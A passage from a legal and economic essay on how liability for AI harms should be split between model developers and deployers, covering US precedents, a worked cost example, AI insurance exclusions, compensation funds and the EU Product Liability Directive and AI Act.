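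It may also be hard to say what a reasonable model would do. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same model, the court would be comparing the model with itself. Diamantis has acknowledged how hard the problem is, and in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets out criteria that any scheme of this kind should meet and finds that most available schemes fail them.

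On a gig-work website called RentAHuman, AI agents post tasks and people accept them for pay. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the other party to the contract could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account or the website. The agent cannot be a party because it is not a legal person. An injured worker would have to establish which company hired him before he could begin the usual argument about whether he was an employee.

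### Cloud hosts and franchisors

Developers would benefit most from being compared to basic infrastructure providers, such as cloud hosts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that American law gives providers of some very widely used technologies near-total protection from liability when other people misuse them. It imagines that humans were still apes until somebody found a spring that gave them intelligence, and asks whether that person should be liable for everything anyone did with it afterwards. Because people can use intelligence for almost anything, almost any harm is foreseeable, so the paper concludes that liability for frontier AI would in practice be strict.

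This argument is about misuse, and is much less convincing when an honest customer asks an ordinary question and gets a false answer. The developer's model writes the chatbot's replies, unlike a cloud host, which stores a bank's website but doesn't write it. The comparison fits better when a cloud company only runs a model that someone else trained. Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence law can take account of a technology's wide benefits in setting how much care is reasonable.

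A franchisor, such as a burger chain that licenses its name and methods to locally owned restaurants, has more in common with a developer because it sets rules for independent businesses, inspects them and can end the relationship. American courts often ask whether the franchisor controlled the particular part of the business that caused the harm. Under this approach, a developer would answer for its safety filters but not for the bank's out-of-date list of charges. The main difference is that customers know the burger chain's name but may not know the developer's.

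Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that courts should focus on whether a large company can monitor and punish the business that caused the harm. This broader principle covers ride-hailing drivers, online sellers and app developers. An AI developer that provides its model through an API can often monitor and punish a deployer, and the threat of losing access is more serious when the deployer has few alternatives. The principle is less helpful if the developer has agreed not to keep the deployer's data, or if the harmful exchange looks like an ordinary conversation. Michael Flynn, whom Van Loo cites, argued in 1993 that vicarious liability was inappropriate for franchises.

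Regulators can also require one company to police another without proving that one acts for the other. Van Loo describes how the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to monitor and punish the developers of apps that used its platform. A similar order could require an AI developer to police its deployers.

### Amazon and its sellers

American courts have spent years deciding whether Amazon is liable for dangerous goods that other companies sell on its website. In one case, a retractable dog leash snapped and blinded a Pennsylvania woman in one eye. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Amazon could count as the seller, partly because it did not let customers contact the vendor directly (Insurance Journal's *Federal Court Says Amazon Can Be Sued Over Defective Product* (2019)). The full court later set the ruling aside to rehear the case, which then settled.

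A California appeals court ruled the same way in 2020, in a case about a replacement laptop battery. Carrier Management (2020) reports that the court stressed Amazon's pivotal role in every step of the purchase. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), California's courts now look at what a platform does to get a product to the customer.

Texas took a narrower view. A woman named McMillan bought a remote control through Amazon, and her small daughter swallowed its battery. The seller was based in China and never responded to the lawsuit, even after McMillan tried to serve it through a state office, according to Courthouse News. The Texas Supreme Court still ruled in 2021 that Amazon was not strictly liable, because it had never owned the remote (U.S. Chamber of Commerce). Someone injured by a bankrupt start-up's chatbot therefore cannot assume that a court will make the AI developer pay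 just because nobody else can.

These cases apply most directly to companies that sell access to other developers' models, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) suggested that such a marketplace could minimise its liability by not strictly controlling sellers. Following that advice is riskier in California, where a court may consider the marketplace's whole role in the sale. A frontier developer that sells its own model is more like the company that made the laptop battery, whose liability for a defect was never in doubt.

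Families in Washington state sued Amazon after relatives killed themselves with sodium nitrite bought on its website. In February 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the families could sue for negligence, and rejected the argument that suicide always breaks the chain of causation (Mishra (2026), *Amazon Denied Immunity in Sodium Nitrite Suicide Lawsuits*). The privacy group EPIC had argued that Amazon's customer data helps it predict how people will use a product (EPIC, *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*). Families suing AI companies could make the same argument about stored conversations. But the ruling does not bind courts in other states, and it concerned a chemical, which is plainly a product.

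Regulation can also make a company act on a danger before anyone settles who is liable for the harm. In 2024 the US product safety regulator classed Amazon as a distributor of goods that it stores and ships for other sellers, which made it responsible for recalls (Legal Examiner's *Injured by an Amazon Product*). An API developer would find a recall much easier because it can replace a faulty model on its own servers without customers returning anything, so it has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

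### The maker of a part

When the model itself is faulty, its developer is best compared to a component supplier such as a brake maker, which is liable if its part is defective but normally not if a carmaker misuses a sound one. Blycha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They divide a system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and suggest making whoever controls a layer liable for its failure. They add that a document naming the deployer as the system's owner does not by itself make the deployer responsible for layers it cannot control.

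The approach has trouble with failures that come from how the layers interact, such as when the mental health chatbot reported a user's stressful day as a crisis even though each part worked as intended. A court would then have to divide liability among the companies or assign it to the one that could most easily have checked the result.

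## How the division of liability changes what each company does to prevent harm

Companies decide how much to spend on safety before an accident happens, based on what they expect one to cost them. That estimate depends on how they expect courts to divide liability. A rule that sends every claim to the deployer may therefore lead the developer to train its model less carefully, even if victims always get paid.

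### When a precaution is worth its cost

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. Banning cars would end road deaths, but hardly anyone thinks a ban would be worthwhile. Calabresi suggested that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it.

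The economist Steven Shavell developed a formal theory of how liability affects care. In its simplest version, a company takes a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × what the company would have to pay

From society's point of view, a company should weigh the cost of a precaution against the full harm it could prevent. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm will reject many precautions that are worth taking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the ideal conditions under which economists can prove that liability produces the right amount of care. These include rational, well-informed and uninsured companies, and courts that work properly.

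It is not obvious who can avoid AI accidents most cheaply. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that it is developers rather than users or operators. *Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility for AI agents by type of failure. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's permitted scope, a website for careless login security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. But when two companies could each reduce the risk of the same accident, making only one of them pay may be a mistake.

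### A worked example

Suppose a company (the deployer) sells an app that tells carers how much medicine to give, using a developer's model through an API. Each year there is a 4 per cent chance that a wrong answer injures someone, causing $1,000,000 of harm. The developer can spend $8,000 a year on extra training and testing, which cuts that chance by 2 percentage points. The deployer can pay a pharmacist $4,000 a year to check answers, which cuts it by 1 point.

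If neither company acts, there is a 4 per cent chance each year of $1,000,000 in harm, so the expected harm is $40,000 a year. If both act, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected harm to $10,000. Their precautions cost $12,000, which brings the total cost to $22,000, the lowest possible.

| Who pays for the harm | Developer's saving from its $8,000 precaution | Deployer's saving from its $4,000 precaution | Who takes care | Total yearly cost |
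|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer, which has $200,000 | $0 | $2,000 | Nobody | $40,000 |
| A solvent deployer, which indemnifies the developer | $0 | $10,000 | Deployer | $34,000 |
| Only the developer | $20,000 | $0 | Developer | $28,000 |
| Both, half each, and both are solvent | $10,000 | $5,000 | Both | $22,000 |
| Both, jointly and severally, but the deployer has only $200,000 | $16,000 | $2,000 | Developer | $28,000 |
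| The same, but the developer requires the pharmacist's checks | $16,000 | $2,000 | Both | $22,000 |

A deployer with $200,000 can lose no more than that, however badly its app injures someone. Hiring the pharmacist would save it 1 per cent of $200,000, or $2,000, so it does not hire her. The developer in the first row has nothing to lose. An indemnity from a solvent deployer gets the victim paid in full and gives the deployer a reason to hire the pharmacist, but the developer still has no reason to improve the model.

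Joint and several liability makes the developer pay the $800,000 that the poorer deployer cannot. The developer then also has a reason to want the pharmacist's checks, because they would save it $8,000 a year. It could make the checks a condition of access and lower its fee by a few thousand dollars to compensate the deployer, which would leave both companies better off. Developers' terms already tell deployers to consider human review, and a developer that had to pay for accidents would have more reason to find out whether deployers carry it out.

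If each company instead owed only its own half, the developer would still train the model and the poorer deployer would still not hire the pharmacist, but the victim would collect $700,000 rather than $1,000,000.

In this example, the split need not be equal, because both companies take care if the developer's share is anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, hiring the pharmacist would save the deployer only $3,000, so it would not hire her. If the precautions cost $12,000 and $6,000, they would still be worth taking, but each company would act only if it bore at least 60 per cent of the harm, so no split would work. A negligence rule can solve this problem by making a careless company liable for more than a fixed share, provided the court can tell what a careful company would have done.

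The example assumes that whoever is liable pays whether or not it was careless, that victims always claim, and that claims cost nothing to bring. The companies have no insurance and no reputation to protect, and they care only about average costs. Each precaution works equally well with or without the other. Neither company can make a deal about the other's precautions, except in the last row.

The example also involves only one app. If ten similar apps used the same model, the developer's $8,000 would reduce expected harm by $200,000 a year, while each deployer would have to hire its own pharmacist.

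### Bargaining around the law

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people could bargain freely and enforce their agreements at no cost, they would reach an efficient result whoever the law made liable. For example, the extra training would save the solvent deployer that indemnifies the developer $20,000 a year, and it costs the developer only $8,000. If the deployer offered $10,000 for the training, both would gain, and the total cost would fall to $22,000.

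In practice, the deployer would struggle to check whether it got what it paid for. A 4 per cent yearly risk means an accident about once every 25 years, and a 2 per cent risk about once every 50, so the deployer could not tell from its own experience whether the training had worked. It could ask for the developer's test results, but developers publish few details that others can check, and a small deployer that buys on standard terms can rarely demand more.

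A lack of money can prevent the deal even if everyone has full information. A deployer with $200,000 would not pay $8,000 a year for the developer's training, however good the contract, because the training is worth only 2 per cent of $200,000 to it, or $4,000 a year.

Most of the benefit would go to the patients, who have no part in the negotiations and face $32,000 a year in expected losses that this deployer could never pay. The app's customers could in principle pay more for a safer product, if they could recognise one, but a neighbour who breathes in toxic gas because of a hardware shop's chatbot had no chance to bargain with anyone.

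### Models of the AI supply chain

Economists and computer scientists have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to AI developers and their customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses add their own safety training and compete for customers. At first, only the businesses pay for accidents.

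Even so, the developer has some reason to invest, because businesses will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because its training benefits every business and it captures only part of the gain through its fees. A developer that captures a third of the gain, for example, stops spending when another dollar of training brings its customers less than three dollars. The businesses might all be better off if they paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more if it charges a flat subscription instead of the fee per unit of text that many APIs charge.

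In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer changes neither safety spending nor profits, because the developer raises its fees to cover its new costs. This is Coase's result, and it depends on similar conditions. The developer and each business must be able to negotiate over the business's safety spending, and everyone must pay what they owe, so the result does not apply to the deployer with $200,000.

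In the model, new liability gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also lowers profits, which makes them less willing to invest. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the harm. More spending on safety is not always justified, even when consumers' injuries are counted, because safer products sell more and each sale may carry some risk that training cannot remove.

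*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents another model, in which minimum safety standards that apply only to deployers can make products less safe. Suppose that without regulation a product would reach a safety score of 10, with 4 points from the developer's work and 6 from the deployer's. If a new law requires deployers to bring the product to at least 9, the developer can do nothing and leave the deployer to do all the work, so the product ends up at 9. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with three deployers in different fields, a standard for deployers alone made two of the three products less safe. Standards for both the developer and the deployers did better, and in some cases left all the companies better off.

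Tsoy found no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The backfiring prediction is a weak basis for a law because it disappears under other reasonable assumptions. Both models are also theoretical, and the earlier one concerns safety standards, not liability. In both models, however, a developer may do too little to prevent harm when deployers bear the consequences.

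### Character.AI and other defendants that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages it may owe. A well-known company that has raised a lot of investment can still be judgment-proof.

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after it and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and other families. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Unless its other assets bring in much more, some creditors are likely to lose money.

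The company proposed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The buyer in such a sale generally does not take on the old debts, so people with claims have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Lenders with security over particular assets are normally paid first, and injured people usually share what is left with other ordinary creditors. If those creditors receive 30 cents on the dollar, a family with a $10 million award gets $3 million.

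The assets offered in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale included AI models, training data and users' private conversations, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia together filed a notice in the case, and Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models. A higher price would help injured users who have unpaid claims, but part of that price might come from selling their own conversations.

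Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows why a second defendant matters, because a viable claim against Google could be worth much more than an unpaid claim against the company. The bankruptcy does not prove that liability ruined the company, or that it took fewer precautions because it was short of money. Character Technologies also trained its own models, so it was not a typical API deployer.

The largest developers can pay for almost any ordinary accident. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that a company can insure. It was less clear whether smaller private developers such as Mistral and Cohere could, because much of their value lay in software, brands and skilled staff, which may bring in little money if the company fails. A rule that shifts liability to the developer therefore works best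 when the developer is large.

Reed and colleagues note that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. One way to deal with the poorest deployers is to require proof, before they start operating, that they can pay claims. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside for future claims).

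### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies often covered harm from AI because they did not mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber" two decades ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

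Insurers are now doing the same with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
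- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a business's products and completed work.

If the hardware shop's policy contained CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay for the neighbour's injuries. The property manager whose agent moved a plumbing appointment could likewise have to pay for the burst water heater without insurance. Coverage will be harder to determine if an employee uses a chatbot to draft a safety manual and a customer is injured after following it, because the insurer and the business may disagree about whether the injury "arose out of" AI. Lyons expects a new generation of such disputes.

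Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, and a lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to do so. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, though this is not a count of the businesses that had lost cover. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". As a broker, Marsh has an interest in keeping cover available.

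Insurers have good reason to be careful. A driver's mistake usually causes one crash, while a faulty model can make the same mistake for thousands of people before anyone notices. Insurers also have little history to use in estimating losses. Even if a business has cover, it may run out. In Trout's example, a policy pays up to $5 million per claim. If one error leads to 50 lawsuits, they may count as a single claim, limiting the total payment to $5 million.

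Businesses can buy standalone AI insurance. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it was offering up to $25 million of cover per organisation, backed by the Lloyd's insurance market. It later joined the insurer Chaucer in a product that combines AI cover of $25 million or more with $10 million of cyber cover, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The two policies set out in advance how to divide a loss that involves both a cyber incident and an AI failure, which may spare the customer a dispute between insurers.

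In November the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers agents that exceed their authorised scope or act without required approval, as well as unsafe or inaccurate output. This fits the property manager's case well. The policy is "non-admitted", so the state fund that pays claims when an insurer fails usually does not protect policyholders.

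The deployer with $200,000 has little reason to insure fully against the $1,000,000 accident. If it takes no precautions, full cover would cost at least $40,000 a year, the insurer's average loss. If it goes uninsured, it expects to pay only 4 per cent of $200,000, or $8,000 a year. It would probably buy full cover only if the law or the developer required it. The pharmacist's checks would then reduce a fair premium by $10,000, so hiring her would be worthwhile.

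This works only if the insurer knows whether the pharmacist is doing her job. Otherwise the premium is the same whether she does it or not, and the insured company may take less care because someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can respond by inspecting the business, refusing cover to careless companies or making them pay part of each loss.

AI developers hold much of the necessary information. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that traditional insurers don't have enough information without data from the models themselves, and that companies that monitor AI agents closely can price the risk better. It suggests charging for each use of a model, plus a liability premium that is higher when the result is harder to check. A developer could then charge more for an answer about medicine than for a poem.

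Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to be most useful for catastrophes that harm third parties. Trout proposes requiring a few large developers to insure against these catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Routine accidents to customers give less reason to intervene, in Trout's view, because customers can abandon unsafe products. That argument is weaker when customers cannot tell which developer's model a product uses.

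### Compensation funds and the burden of proof

Insurance does not help a victim who cannot prove that anyone is liable. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, borrows several remedies from other areas of American law, and some bills and model laws would adopt similar rules for AI.

One model for dividing liability comes from the Superfund law on toxic waste. When several companies have polluted a site, a company that wants to pay only for its own share has to prove what that share is. An AI version would let the victim recover first and leave the developer and the deployer to sort out their shares. Each would then have a reason to keep and produce records. But a small deployer may not be able to prove its share if the important test results belong to the developer, so a court would need to order the developer to disclose them.

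Hilbert also discusses a presumption that an AI system was defective if it caused a foreseeable type of harm. The company could escape liability by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This presumption could affect how much care companies take, as well as who wins in court. In the medicine example, spending $8,000 on training saves a solely liable developer $20,000 in liability if every victim wins. If only three in ten can prove their case, the developer saves $6,000, so it stops paying for the training. If the presumption raises that to five in ten, it saves $10,000 and the training is worthwhile again.

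A compensation fund could pay victims without deciding which company was at fault. American vaccine makers pay a tax on each dose, which funds payments to people with certain injuries. According to Hilbert, about 60 per cent of the awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must also contribute to a shared insurance pool. For AI, the equivalent might be a small charge on API use.

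A fund like this could pay the bank customer who cannot afford to sue over £4,000, or a family whose only defendant is bankrupt. But if the fund replaced liability entirely and charged companies a flat amount, they would have no reason to take care. The developer in the medicine example would pay the same whether or not it spent $8,000 on training, so nobody would take precautions and the total cost would return to $40,000. Charging companies more after accidents would help, but the fund would then have to establish whose model or product was responsible. Hilbert proposes funds as an addition to fault-based liability, which avoids some of this problem.

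### Objections to more liability

Liability can discourage useful products as well as careless ones. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models an AI company and a doctor who may be liable if an AI tool leads to the wrong treatment. The tool performs worse for disadvantaged patients. The doctor may respond by using it less for those patients, so a rule meant to protect them can reduce their access to AI. Doctors may use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate and too much again when it is high, depending on how far liability leads the company to change the tool's design.

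Whether withdrawing a product is a loss depends on what the product was worth. Suppose the medicine app earns $15,000 a year before the cost of precautions and accidents. The deployer with $200,000 would keep selling it, because it expects to pay only $8,000 in damages for the $40,000 of harm the app causes. If the companies had to pay for all the harm, they would withdraw the app, because even with both precautions their costs would be $22,000. That is a good result if carers can simply read the label, but a bad one if they make more mistakes without the app. The companies would withdraw it in either case, because a court that awards damages for the app's errors does not give them credit for the errors it prevents.

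Small companies also complain that a developer that may have to pay for its customers' accidents could refuse to supply start-ups, or demand insurance they cannot afford. But making only deployers liable is hard on small businesses too. Laufer and colleagues point out that placing every safety requirement on deployers could burden the "little guy" and slow the adoption of AI. Joint liability at least gives the developer a reason to help a promising small customer become safer, instead of only telling it to be careful.

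Open-weight models are harder to fit into such a system. Their developers may earn nothing from a particular use, and they cannot set conditions for access or correct copies that others have already downloaded. Full liability for every later use could stop them from releasing models. Hilbert suggests that with adequate warnings, responsibility could shift from the developer of an open model to the businesses and people who use it. This would place responsibility on those who control how the model is used, but it would leave some victims with only a small deployer to sue. In Tsoy's model, businesses that use an open model generally end up with less total safety training than those that buy access from a developer, because they do not benefit from the developer's continuing investment.

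Dividing liability can also add to the cost of litigation. In the medicine example, making the two solvent companies each pay half costs $6,000 a year less than making only the developer pay. With both precautions in place, an accident happens once in 100 years on average, so the shared rule is still cheaper unless arguments over who owes what add more than $600,000 to the cost of each accident. That is possible in a case with several experts and two large law firms. Fixed shares would reduce the cost of these arguments but would sometimes charge the wrong company.

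## What European Union law does about the gap

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, contains several of the rules that scholars have proposed for AI, including joint liability along a supply chain and presumptions that make a defect easier to prove. It applies to products launched from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 law, which still governs products launched earlier. The original text applied to products launched after 9 December, which left those launched on that day under neither law. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to "after 8 December".

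The EU's AI Act sets rules that regulators enforce against companies that build, supply or use AI, but it gives injured people no right to compensation.

### Software as a product

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive's definition of a product includes software. According to its recitals, which explain the law and guide courts but do not bind them, this holds whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals also describe providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An American developer should therefore fail in the EU if it argues that it sells a service because its model never leaves its own servers. Even if a court did see the model as a service, the directive treats a digital service as a component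 when a product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and a chatbot can do little without its model.

The directive applies less clearly to what a chatbot writes, because its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a columnist's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A developer sued over medical advice is likely to cite that case. The victim could answer that the advice was produced by running software, not written by a columnist. Her argument seems better, because otherwise the directive would cover an AI system that controls an insulin pump but not one that tells a patient how much insulin to inject.

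A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's launch. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that can replace its model at any time keeps that control. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. This addresses the legal side of Matthias's problem of the learning lift, though the executive stranded in his example would not be compensated for missing a meeting.

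### Claims against both companies

If a company builds a defective component into its product, the victim can sue the maker of the product, the maker of the component, or both, and the two are jointly and severally liable. A deployer that builds a faulty model into its chatbot cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the deployer's instructions.

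When a developer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the company that imported the product or component and the developer's authorised representative in the EU are liable too. If the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold the product to name one of them or its own supplier. If the shop does not do so within a month, it becomes liable itself.

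No contract can limit what these companies owe the injured person. They also can't avoid liability just by warning users, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. In Georgia, by contrast, ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

The companies can still shift the cost between themselves. A developer that has paid the victim can pursue the deployer under national law, and the directive contains no general ban on the indemnities in developers' standard terms. It does have a special rule for small software suppliers, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A company that builds such a supplier's software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim damages from the supplier. This could protect a five-person firm that writes part of a carmaker's navigation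 system. But when a product is built on an AI API, the small company is often the deployer, and the rule doesn't protect a deployer that owes an indemnity to a large developer.

### Help with proof

The victim has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- **Disclosure:** once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to compile the evidence and present it in an understandable form.
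- **Presumed defect:** the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.
- **Presumed causation:** if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
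- **Excessive difficulty:** if a case is too technically complex for her to prove a defect or causation, she only has to show that it is likely. She does not need to explain how the AI system works.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A model's general tendency to invent facts is well known, so a developer could hardly use this defence for it, but might try it for a new and strange failure.

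The duty to disclose evidence covers only the parties to the lawsuit. The victim must also disclose evidence that the defendant shows it needs to answer the claim. National law determines whether she can get evidence from other companies, or from anyone before she sues. A patient who sues only a clinic may therefore never see the developer's test results, which gives her a reason to sue both.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

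Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

A child who becomes clinically depressed after sexualised conversations with a chatbot could therefore have a claim under EU law. But Ramakrishnan fears that American negligence law may offer such a child nothing. The homeowner whose water heater burst could claim for her damaged belongings if she lived in the EU and the agent was defective.

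People cannot claim under the directive for purely financial loss, or for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. If the customer whose bank charged her for early repayment lived in Dublin, she would have to rely on contract law, negligence or consumer law. Job applicants rejected by a biased screening tool would have to rely on discrimination law. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company.

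The directive also does not require companies to carry insurance. If everyone liable is insolvent, a country may, but need not, compensate victims through a special fund. When the deployer is bankrupt, joint liability helps a victim only if she can show that the model itself was defective.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside any commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so the victim may be able to sue only that business.

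### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described their progress when the deadline was less than four months away.

| Progress by August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden |
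| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

Some of these countries have since acted. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that Germany's new product liability law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a victim there generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but neither is as useful to her as a new statute.

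EU countries are not supposed to make the directive's rules stricter or weaker, but it leaves them some choices. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not let companies use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will, except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulty" test, which could help people harmed by AI if the EU's courts allow those versions.

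### What the AI Act requires companies to tell each other

Under the AI Act, a business that builds a chatbot on another company's model and runs it under its own name is usually both the chatbot's "provider" and its "deployer." The company that developed the model is the provider of that model.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build on them. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, its intended tasks, the developer's rules on acceptable use and the kinds of data used in training. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to be classed as posing systemic risk. The documentation should help a business decide whether a model suits its purpose, but it need not include reports of what went wrong for other customers.

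The Act adds stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
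- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose assistant and turns it into a tool for rejecting job applicants. The employer becomes the tool's provider. The original provider loses that role but must give the employer technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing.

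The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which is a large exception. Such a ban may stop some dangerous uses, but an employer that ignores it will get less information about the dangers.

A business that builds a high-risk system on a model, instead of adapting a finished product, needs a written agreement with the developer. It must specify the information, technical access and other help the business needs to comply with the Act. A small deployer could use this rule to ask for more than the developer's standard terms offer. But trade secrets remain protected, and the Act does not set a minimum list of documents for this agreement. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms, though companies will not have to use them.

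Businesses that use high-risk systems must also assign competent people to oversee them, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A victim has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, starting when she knew or should have known of her injury, the defect and whom to sue. The logs could be gone before she sues, unless she asks for them early or another law requires longer storage.

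### Dates and consequences

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable and notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

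| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for those developers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The rules on changing a system's purpose and on written supplier agreements take effect on the two later dates. A type of high-risk system already on the market by then generally does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

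Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, none of which go to the victim. But a breach may help her to win a civil claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court should presume that a high-risk system was defective if it lacked safeguards or logging that the Act required and that were meant to prevent the harm she suffered. Incomplete documentation for deployers is less certain to have the same effect, because a court might not regard the documentation as a safety requirement. National law may also help. In Germany, for example, someone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others can be liable for the resulting harm, though courts would have to decide which parts of the Act count as such a law.

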